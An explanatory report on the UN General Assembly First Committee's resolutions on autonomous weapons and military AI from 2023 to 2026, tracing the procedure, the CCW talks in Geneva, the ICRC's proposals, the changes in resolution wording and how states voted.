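# The UN General Assembly's First Committee and its resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI

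## How the First Committee works and how autonomous weapons reached it

The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All 193 UN member states belong to it, and each has one vote. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with Austria as lead sponsor. Since 2024 it has also passed a separate resolution each year on artificial intelligence in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. Both run alongside older talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other kinds of arms. The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate rules on them.

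An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines the term in nearly the same way. The weapon carries a generalised target profile and strikes when its sensors detect a match, so its user cannot determine beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. A munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar transmitter it detects fits the definition, but a drone whose pilot chooses the target from a video feed does not, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, since a simple sensor and a fixed rule can select targets, but AI makes its effects far harder to predict, as the ICRC argued in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development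 of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). UN titles use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but states have never agreed on a legal definition, and the Assembly's 2025 resolution uses the term without defining it.

Military AI is a wider category that covers any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, including intelligence, logistics and targeting advice as well as weapons. Software that ranks possible targets for an officer, who then decides, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon.

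### From draft to resolution

The Assembly's regular session opens each September. After two weeks of general debate, the work moves into six main committees, according to *UN General Assembly First Committee* by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The First Committee meets from early October to early November. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) lists three phases for that year's session: a general debate from 8 to 17 October, thematic discussions until 28 October, and action on the drafts from 30 October to 6 November. The 2026 timetable followed the same pattern, with drafts due by noon on 15 October.

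A resolution begins as a draft that one state, or a small group, writes and circulates to other delegations. Austria's first draft went through consultations in Geneva and New York, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty. Once the sponsors submit the text, the UN secretariat issues it with an "L" number. The 2025 draft on autonomous weapons is numbered A/C.1/80/L.41, which stands for General Assembly, First Committee, 80th session, limited distribution, document 41. That draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), is dated 14 October and lists 21 states as sponsors, from Austria and Belgium to Tonga and Venezuela.

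Other states can co-sponsor a draft later. Co-sponsorship creates no legal duty, but it shows hesitant delegations how wide the support is. The 2023 draft had 43 sponsors, including Austria. The wording can still change at this stage. The UN reissues a rewritten draft with "Rev.1" after its number, and a sponsor can make a small correction orally, as happened with L.41.

In the last phase, the committee takes the drafts one by one. If no delegation asks for a vote, the chair declares the draft adopted without one. Otherwise, the draft passes if yes votes outnumber no votes, and abstentions do not count. A delegation may also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, which allows a state to oppose one clause and still support the whole draft. L.41 passed on 6 November 2025 with 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA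 resolution on autonomous weapons*. Before or after a vote, a state may give a short statement of its reasons, called an explanation of vote. These statements are worth reading closely because a state can vote yes with heavy reservations that the tally does not show.

The committee cannot adopt resolutions for the General Assembly. It sends its recommendations in a report to the full Assembly, called the plenary. In 2025 these included 60 draft resolutions and four draft decisions. The plenary then holds its own vote, usually in December. Both bodies have the same 193 members, so the outcome rarely changes, but the vote counts do, because some delegations are absent and a few governments reconsider. Austria's first draft resolution on autonomous weapons passed the committee by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, on 1 November 2023, and the plenary by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, on 22 December.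 A text becomes a General Assembly resolution and receives its number only after this second vote. Austria's became 78/241, the 241st resolution of the 78th session.

A resolution can lead to further work. Resolution 78/241 requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the ICRC says in *Autonomous weapons* that it was among the bodies that submitted views. The report came out in July 2024 as document A/79/88. According to its opening, reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), it contains a consolidated summary of states' submissions and the Secretary-General's own conclusions. The 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in 2025 that were open to all states. Each resolution has also put the subject on the next session's agenda, which gives the sponsors a regular opportunity to propose a new text.

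### What a resolution can and cannot do

General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, even those that vote for them. Article 11 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to consider the principles governing disarmament and to make recommendations. The four operative paragraphs of the 2025 text on autonomous weapons open with "Underlines", "Stresses", "Calls upon" and "Decides", and the decision concerns only the Assembly's own agenda for the following year. A government would break no law merely by ignoring the other three paragraphs, but international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, still binds it through treaties and custom.

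There are reasons to keep expectations of First Committee resolutions modest. The Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons, and nine states have them today. Reaching Critical Will, which has reported on the First Committee since 2002, complains that the committee has become a "resolution-generating machine" whose members table and vote on much the same texts every year. It still finds resolutions useful because they can point to emerging standards of behaviour and record which governments stand apart from the rest. Those that pass by consensus also show which subjects are ready for negotiation, though every resolution on autonomous weapons so far has met opposition.

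The Assembly can take the stronger step of convening a treaty conference by majority vote. It did so for nuclear weapons in December 2016, and the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the following July. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, none of which has nuclear weapons. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025 did not convene such a conference.

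The CCW makes decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether the parties agree, and any party can block a decision by objecting. The convention has 128 parties, so more than sixty UN members have no say in its decisions. A mandate to negotiate a new protocol (a separate agreement attached to the convention) also requires consensus, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments before the CCW's review conference that November.

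A serious argument for the consensus rule is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW, and rules they accepted would cover armed forces that a treaty made without them might not. But the rule also causes delay. Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2023 that most states in the talks supported new international rules and that a small number had blocked progress. A majority in the First Committee can outvote those few states, but the resulting resolution is not legally binding.

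### From Heyns's report to the expert group

The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights issue rather than a disarmament one. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor serving as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Heyns doubted that machines could reliably tell civilians from combatants, or weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, as the law requires. He also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing when no person had chosen the victim, and whether governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. He granted that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, but his deeper objection was that even if a machine could follow the rules, it might still be morally wrong to let it decide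 that a human being should die.

Heyns proposed national moratoria rather than an immediate ban. He called on states to suspend the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of such weapons until they had agreed an international framework, so those who wanted to go ahead would have had to secure agreement first. He also asked for a high-level panel to work on the framework.

In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed instead to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014, and two more followed in 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations, mostly diplomats with legal and military advisers. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that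 humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The next review conference, in December 2021, extended the talks but did not turn them into negotiations.

The move to Geneva also narrowed the subject. The CCW covers armed conflict, whereas Heyns's mandate included killings by police. The Assembly's later resolutions partly restore the broader scope by affirming that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons.

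### The ICRC position and the two-tier approach

By 2021 many governments had said they wanted limits on autonomous weapons, but there was little agreement on what those limits should be. The ICRC had been urging states to set limits since 2015. In May 2021 its president, Peter Maurer, presented a specific proposal to diplomats. He argued in a speech that new binding rules would clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and fill gaps in that law, including ethical gaps.

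The ICRC's position, dated 12 May 2021, asks for two prohibitions. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. The ICRC's main ground is that such weapons have indiscriminate effects. The other would cover autonomous weapons that apply force against persons, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and combatants who are out of the fight. All remaining autonomous weapons would stay lawful under a combination of four kinds of limit:

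- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military objectives by nature;
- on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- on the interaction between human and machine, with effective supervision and the means to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

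The phrase "by nature" is important. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC uses the bus example to warn that a vehicle may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, wrote in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* that the structure of the ICRC's proposal was as significant as its call for new law. That structure, which diplomats came to call the two-tier approach, prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates all the others. It spread partly because states could accept it without accepting the specific rules the ICRC proposed. In 2022 a group of European governments, including France and Germany, proposed their own two-part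 scheme, which would ban only systems operating completely outside human control. So knowing that a state supports "two tiers" gives us little idea of what it would prohibit.

The difference remained in the summer of 2026. The expert group's draft report, as the ICRC described it in August, would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and would require human judgement and control. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked states to include both provisions, but still called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations.

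The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people is largely practical. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, since wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers are protected. It adds that these weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The opposing argument is that better technology could spare civilians, which the Assembly accepted in its 2025 text as possible "in certain circumstances". In an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have instead brought widespread devastation. This is a fair warning against overselling technology, but it concerns high-technology warfare in general. It does not compare autonomous weapons with weapons that people aim, so it does not settle which are more precise.

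### The road to the first resolution and the appeals since

When the expert group could not move to negotiations, Austria took the subject to New York. In October 2022 it delivered a joint statement to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The statement described serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and called for appropriate rules and measures, wording that could suit both governments that wanted a treaty and those that preferred good practices. Joint statements involve no vote and start no work, but this one showed Austria how many states might support a resolution.

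Regional conferences brought more states into the debate. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the states of Latin America and the Caribbean in Belén, where more than thirty of them adopted a communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a similar declaration at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago that September. Opponents in the CCW could not veto either text, and both meetings helped smaller states form a position on a subject that Geneva specialists had dominated. When Austria tabled its draft that autumn, eleven of the 43 sponsors came from the region.

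The New Agenda for Peace, a July 2023 policy brief by Secretary-General António Guterres, recommended that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would prohibit those that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other types.

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's new president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the deadline in a joint appeal. They called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed and asked for a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. The restrictions they listed for other autonomous weapons closely followed the ICRC's 2021 position. Their example of an unacceptable weapon was one controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This description is imprecise, because engineers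 can freeze a trained model before they deploy it, though it may still behave unexpectedly in surroundings unlike its training data. Less than four weeks later the committee approved Austria's draft, which asked for a report. Stop Killer Robots regretted that the draft did not ask for negotiations.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call on 25 August 2026, in a statement that the ICRC published. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the line they had drawn three years earlier. They now asked states only to begin negotiations, which in 2023 they had wanted finished by 2026. They had named no forum in the first appeal, but they now called the CCW's review conference in November the "clearest path available", although any one party could block agreement there.

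PBS noted that the appeal did not call for a blanket ban, and that the two organisations had not confirmed any use of such weapons on the battlefield, although the ICRC had called them "already a reality" in its June paper. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC legal division's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, stressed to reporters that the organisation wanted to prohibit only two categories (Al-Monitor, 2026).

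In a June paper, the ICRC also asked states to use a First Committee resolution to reaffirm the urgency of beginning negotiations. Gisel then addressed the committee, and the ICRC published the *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October, the day before the deadline for drafts. Five weeks later, the review conference ended without what the ICRC (2026) called a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

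## What the autonomous weapons resolutions say and what they set in motion

The first resolution that Austria and its partners brought through the General Assembly, 78/241 of December 2023, is two pages long and has only four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the CCW's expert group. In the next two, it requests the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states, to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to submit a "substantive report" to the following session with all the views in an annex. The fourth puts the subject on that session's agenda. The resolution does not mention negotiations or a two-tier approach.

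A government could vote for this request without taking any position on a treaty. The request went to all UN members, including the more than sixty outside the CCW, which can attend the Geneva talks only as observers. The Secretary-General had to reflect "the full range of views" and so could not leave out the arguments of governments that wanted no new rules.

### The Secretary-General's report

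The Secretary-General received 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The number of countries is higher because some governments wrote jointly. Well under half of the UN's members took part. Human Rights Watch counted another 33 submissions from the ICRC and civil society groups, whereas Stop Killer Robots' *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025) gives 29 for everyone other than states. The Secretary-General's report (A/79/88) runs to 179 pages, most of which reprint the submissions.

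The concerns fell under the five headings in resolution 78/241: humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical. The humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns largely matched those Heyns had raised in 2013. On security, states feared an arms race, a lower threshold for using force and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The technological concerns included unpredictable behaviour, biased data and hacking. Some states also pointed to possible benefits, such as greater precision and less danger to a country's own soldiers.

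States disagreed about what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" means. Some would limit the term to weapons that operate wholly outside human control, while others would include any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A ban on the first group would affect few weapons that armed forces want, so a government can support it without giving up much.

They also disagreed about where to continue the discussions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, some wanted to keep the subject solely within the CCW, while others preferred to move towards a treaty elsewhere, for instance in the General Assembly. The association's later article, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, describes frustration in many submissions at how little the expert group had achieved after years of deliberation.

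Stop Killer Robots found that 47 of the 58 state submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The Arms Control Association reported this figure alongside a list of prominent countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided. It is easy to read too much into the figure because it counts submissions rather than countries, comes from an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and groups governments that want to ban all targeting of people with governments that would accept much looser limits.

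In the report's conclusions, Guterres repeated his recommendation from the New Agenda for Peace for a binding two-tier treaty by 2026. Article 36 found the report clear on both the need for new law by that date and the lack of progress towards it in the CCW. The recommendation was a year old, but it now appeared in a document the Assembly had requested, which the sponsors of later resolutions could cite.

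### Manila, Freetown and Vienna

Three conferences took place between the committee's vote on the first resolution and the publication of the report. The Philippines hosted states from the Indo-Pacific in Manila on 13 and 14 December 2023, a week before the plenary adopted resolution 78/241. The hosts closed the meeting with a summary that no government had to endorse.

The conference that Sierra Leone hosted in Freetown for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) on 17 and 18 April 2024 went further. The participating governments adopted a communiqué calling for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument. The communiqué gave West Africa a common position like those Latin America and the Caribbean had adopted in 2023.

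Austria's conference, *Humanity at the Crossroads*, followed in Vienna on 29 and 30 April. More than 140 states attended, far more than at either regional meeting. The outcome was a chair's summary, which Austria wrote and invited other governments to associate themselves with. The summary expresses a strong commitment to work urgently towards an international legal instrument. A host can be more ambitious in a chair's summary than in a negotiated declaration, but the summary is weaker evidence of what the participants accept.

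It is hard to tell how much support the conferences added. The Philippines and Sierra Leone co-sponsored the 2023 draft before either hosted a conference. Only three of the 2024 sponsors were new (Brazil, Malawi and the State of Palestine), and none belongs to ECOWAS. Votes in favour in the plenary rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but some of that increase may reflect which delegations were present. The conferences probably did more to give existing supporters arguments and regional backing than to recruit new sponsors.

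### The Pact for the Future and the New York consultations

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on the work of the UN, without a vote. They agreed to urgently advance discussions on autonomous weapons through the existing intergovernmental process, in practice the CCW's expert group, with the aim of developing an instrument. The Pact doesn't specify what kind of instrument, and it omits both Guterres's deadline and his demand that the result be legally binding. Its wording closely follows the expert group's mandate, which the CCW's parties had already accepted by consensus. This helps explain why governments could agree to it without a vote.

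Resolution 79/62, which the Assembly adopted that December, opened a second venue for discussion by providing for two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report (operative paragraphs 7 and 9). To reassure the expert group in Geneva, the sponsors specified that the consultations had to be "in full complementarity with" the group's mandate and help fulfil it. The consultations could still take up proposals that the group had not discussed in detail.

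A few highly militarised states demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) attributed the absence of a negotiating mandate to vigorous opposition from a few states, "notably the United States". Since the Assembly decides by majority, those states could not have blocked a mandate. The sponsors evidently preferred to keep those states' votes, or at least to avoid setting up a rival to the Geneva talks.

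The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were open to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, and civil society, including scientists and industry. Guterres and the ICRC's president opened the meeting by video, and the chair of the expert group briefed delegates on the work in Geneva. The programme then covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, and ended with the regional conferences (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025).

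Ninety-six states attended, about half of the UN's membership, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*. The campaign says human rights law and international criminal law had received less attention in Geneva. Human rights law also covers policing and border control, which the CCW does not. International criminal law affects who could be tried if an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully. Many states, particularly from the Global South, warned that autonomous weapons would spread rapidly, including to armed groups, and could make it easier to start a war.

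Ethics also had its own session. Of the statements that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs posted for it, only Austria's came from a state. The others came from Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. States may well have spoken without submitting a text, but campaigners supplied much of the consultations' written material on ethics.

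The meeting had no power to decide anything and produced no agreed recommendations. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots asked states to meet again in New York and to prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 resolution, 80/57, did neither. It encourages states "to conduct further exchanges" without specifying where or when, which Stop Killer Robots regretted. Two of its four operative paragraphs concern the CCW. In them, the Assembly stresses the urgent need to address autonomous weapons within the convention's objectives and purpose, and calls for more states to join it. It also calls on the parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument that the expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". This is the most specific substantive request in the three resolutions, and it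 is addressed only to the CCW's parties.

The preamble also changed. Resolution 79/62 affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons. The 2025 text omits criminal law but keeps the other three. This does not change the law, because the list begins with "including" and criminal law applies whether or not a resolution mentions it. But the sponsors lost an explicit reference to a subject that the New York consultations had just discussed. The 2025 preamble also contains a sentence, absent from 78/241, reaffirming that no one may use a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. That sentence restates existing law, so a government that thinks existing law is enough can readily agree to it.

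In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked governments to use the coming First Committee session to declare their intention to "urgently commence negotiations". That October the committee adopted its fourth resolution on the subject with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The year before, 156 states had supported the previous resolution, L.41. The General Assembly plenary votes after the committee does, and it voted on the two previous resolutions on 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025.

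### Austria, its partners and the campaigners

Ambassador Alexander Kmentt, the diplomat most closely associated with Austria's effort, was earlier one of the main organisers of the humanitarian campaign among governments that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That campaign also used large conferences and General Assembly votes to get around a stalled disarmament forum. The autonomous weapons resolutions have so far been more cautious, since their sponsors keep returning the subject to the forum where it is stalled.

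The effort continues between sessions. In April 2026 Kmentt addressed a disarmament meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that includes the United States, Russia, China, India and the Southeast Asian states. The Philippines, which co-sponsored every resolution from 2023 to 2025, hosted the meeting with Australia and New Zealand. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (Kmentt, 2026) opens with Austria's experience of regional cooperation as host of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

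Austria's position goes further than the drafts it introduces. When it introduced L.41 in 2025, it told the committee that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained a priority, but the draft contained no red lines. According to Stop Killer Robots, a cross-regional group of states had developed the first text in 2023. A draft that has to suit such a group, and as many other voters as possible, tends to be less ambitious than its lead sponsor wants.

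The list of sponsors has changed. Twenty states appear on all three lists from 2023 to 2025, among them Austria, Belgium, Costa Rica, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. NATO members made up fifteen of the 43 sponsors in 2023, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, but only three of 27 in 2024 and one of 31, Belgium, in 2025. Brazil joined in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela were among those that followed a year later. The resolution began with broad European sponsorship, but its sponsors are now mainly Latin American, Caribbean and Pacific states, along with a few small European ones. None of the NATO members that stopped sponsoring it in 2024 voted against it or abstained in that year's plenary, according to lists published by Human Rights Watch.

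Stop Killer Robots lobbies these governments and sometimes works alongside them. At the New York consultations, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, presented the annex of submissions from organisations, while a UN official presented those from states. The campaign also held a lunchtime event with the Austrian mission on the human rights implications of autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic presented a new report. Such access is unusual for a lobby group and helps explain why human rights became a larger part of the debate in New York.

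Its influence on the operative paragraphs is much smaller. In October 2025 Stop Killer Robots told the First Committee that states committed to action "must support this resolution". After the vote, the campaign called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish for negotiations. The two positions are compatible, because a defeat or a poor result would have hurt the campaign more than a weak text, but supporting almost any draft leaves it with little to bargain with.

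The Holy See, a UN observer state, can speak in the First Committee but cannot vote. It is a full party to the CCW, however, where its formal consent counts as much as that of the United States. It has called for a binding treaty and for a moratorium until states agree on one. Its argument is based on moral agency. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that a machine can make a technical choice among possibilities, but that only human beings can decide in the full sense, and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Like Heyns's deeper objection, this one would apply even if the weapons became more accurate than soldiers. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 resolution adopts it, although both list ethics among the perspectives that states should consider.

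### How far the wording moved

Three phrases give a fair measure of how far the sponsors got from 2023 to 2025.

| Resolution | Role of humans | Two-tier approach | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A topic on which to seek views | Absent | Absent |
| 79/62 (2024) | Important for accountability and for compliance with the law | Noted as part of the Secretary-General's calls | Noted as his call to "urgently conclude" them |
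| 80/57 (2025) | Same wording as in 2024 | Noted as part of the Secretary-General's calls | Noted as his call to "commence" them; CCW parties to complete elements "with a view to" them |

In a single year, the Assembly moved from asking about the role of humans in the use of force to stressing the importance of that role, but it went no further. Its wording does not specify how much control a person must have, over which decisions, or when. Both an officer who approves each strike and one who sets a weapon's target profile days in advance have a role in the use of force. The sponsors did not put the campaigners' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", into the 2025 text.

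The two-tier approach appears in the resolutions only as a position of Secretary-General Guterres. The Assembly notes his call for it, which commits no one, because the Assembly decided in 2001 that "notes" and "takes note of" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. The 2025 wording is also milder than that of the 2024 resolution, which noted his "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude" negotiations. The sponsors removed "repeated" and "urgently", replaced "conclude" with "commence", and added his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". They may have changed the verb because negotiations that had not begun by December 2025 were unlikely to end in 2026. But Guterres had still asked for a treaty by 2026 when he opened the New York consultations in May 2025.

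The language advanced most on negotiations. The 2023 resolution did not use the word, the 2024 resolution used it in reporting the Secretary-General's wish, and in 2025 the Assembly itself used it in an operative paragraph. The phrase "with a view to future negotiations" sets no date, and the Assembly asks the CCW's parties to finish preparing for negotiations rather than to start them. The paragraph also refers to "an instrument" without specifying whether it should be legally binding, so a political declaration would satisfy it. At the review conference in November 2026, the parties agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether any future measures would be binding.

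## Who opposes the autonomous weapons resolutions, and what they changed in Geneva

Few states oppose the autonomous weapons resolutions. In each committee and plenary vote from 2023 to 2025, 13 to 18 states voted no or abstained. That total has changed little, but some of the most heavily armed states have changed their votes.

| Year | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Plenary (yes–no–abstain) | States voting no |
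|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (committee) |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia (plenary) |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (plenary) |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

The names for 2023 come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), those for 2024 from Human Rights Watch, and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2026 figure is Stop Killer Robots' count of yes votes in committee.

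The number of yes votes depends heavily on attendance. In 2023, 177 states voted or abstained in the committee, but only 167 did so in the plenary three days before Christmas. Yes votes fell by twelve, from 164 to 152, while no votes and abstentions together rose from 13 to 15. Absence explains most of the fall, though a few more governments may have changed their votes in ways that cancelled out.

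In both 2024 and 2025, the yes vote rose between committee and plenary. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, traces the 2024 increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In 2025, eight more states took part in the plenary than in the committee, and the yes vote rose by eight.

### Russia and the duplication argument

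Russia voted against all three resolutions from 2023 to 2025. In a November 2025 speech, available from UN Transcripts, it said that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no modernising, and that states have not agreed whether a treaty is advisable. It called the CCW the best forum because it balances humanitarian concerns against lawful defence interests and includes all the key states. It said that taking the subject elsewhere could undermine the expert group's search for consensus. Russia also opposed keeping the item on the Assembly's agenda, since debate in New York might put pressure on the talks in Geneva.

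It also rejected much of the sponsors' reasoning. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce errors, that the draft mentioned only their risks, and that states should not accept "subjective" ethical imperatives. It objected to civil society taking part on an equal footing with governments.

Russia's objection to the paragraph on negotiations had some merit. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and did not mention negotiations. The Assembly added "with a view to future negotiations", but it cannot amend a CCW mandate, so the phrase could only raise expectations. Russia's claim that human rights law applies only in peacetime is much weaker. The International Court of Justice found in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the main treaty on civil and political rights continues to apply in war, apart from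 provisions that a state may lawfully suspend.

The sponsors can answer the charge of duplication by pointing out that more than sixty UN members are outside the CCW and that the resolutions support the expert group's work rather than replace it. Opponents reply that outsiders can join the convention or attend as observers, and a group of fifteen states led by the United Kingdom invited them to do so in 2025. Observers, however, have no say in the parties' decisions. Iran said it abstained because of the CCW's role, although it has not joined the convention, and because the draft did not clearly define the weapons it covered.

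The day after its main statement, Russia said that the New York consultations had merely repeated the well-known positions of a limited number of states, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Some repetition was inevitable because states had long discussed the subject in Geneva. But 96 states attended in New York, while only 49 countries spoke, for themselves or for a group, at the expert group's session in March 2026. The comparison is rough because attending is easier than speaking, but it suggests that the New York consultations reached governments that are less active in Geneva.

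There is also little sign that the resolutions damaged the expert group, which agreed on a text by consensus in September 2026, after three years of Assembly votes.

### The United States changes its vote

The United States resisted a negotiating mandate but voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. It then voted against the 2025 text. It told the committee that the language on negotiations went beyond what the CCW's parties had agreed, that the draft endorsed the New York consultations, which had been "not helpful", and that the draft would bring the subject back to the Assembly in 2026, before anyone knew the outcome of the CCW's review conference.

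The first reason fits the United States' earlier votes, because that language was new in 2025. The second is harder to reconcile with them, because the United States had voted for the resolution that set up those consultations.

A wider change in American policy after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 probably mattered too. In the same session, the United States cast the only vote against the resolution on the nuclear test-ban treaty. It also voted against the cluster munitions resolution after years of abstaining.

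Its objections to the 2025 text were still narrower than Russia's. According to the committee's voting record, published by the United Nations, it voted for the paragraph affirming that human rights law applies and for several others that Russia did not support. The two governments took the same position on the paragraph about negotiations, and again at the review conference a year later, when the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

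### China, India, Israel and the reluctant supporters

China abstained on the resolutions every year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025 it also abstained on all eight preambular paragraphs put to separate votes, including those on concerns about autonomous weapons. This fits its position in the CCW since 2018. China says it supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that a weapon qualifies only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. Abstaining lets China avoid opposing a popular cause without accepting the sponsors' broader approach.

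India moved in the opposite direction from the United States. It voted no in 2023, but in the 2025 plenary it neither opposed the text nor abstained. India has long argued in the CCW that a binding instrument would be premature, and its votes on individual paragraphs suggest it still has reservations. It abstained on the paragraphs about negotiations and human rights law, but voted to take note of the New York consultations and to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda, both of which Russia had criticised.

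Israel abstained in 2023 and, like the United States, voted no in 2025. It has argued in the CCW that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In committee it opposed the paragraph on negotiations but abstained on most of the others.

That paragraph drew more opposition than any other. The plenary kept it by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The whole text received more votes in favour, 164, partly because twenty more states took part in that vote. But Japan, South Korea, Romania, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the paragraph in committee, and none of them opposed the whole text or abstained on it in the plenary.

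All five belonged to the group for which the United Kingdom spoke. The group's other members were Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Poland, Sweden and Türkiye. The group insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge the nature of their outcome. Most of these states were part of the large majority that voted for the resolutions, but their votes are poor evidence that they would join a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

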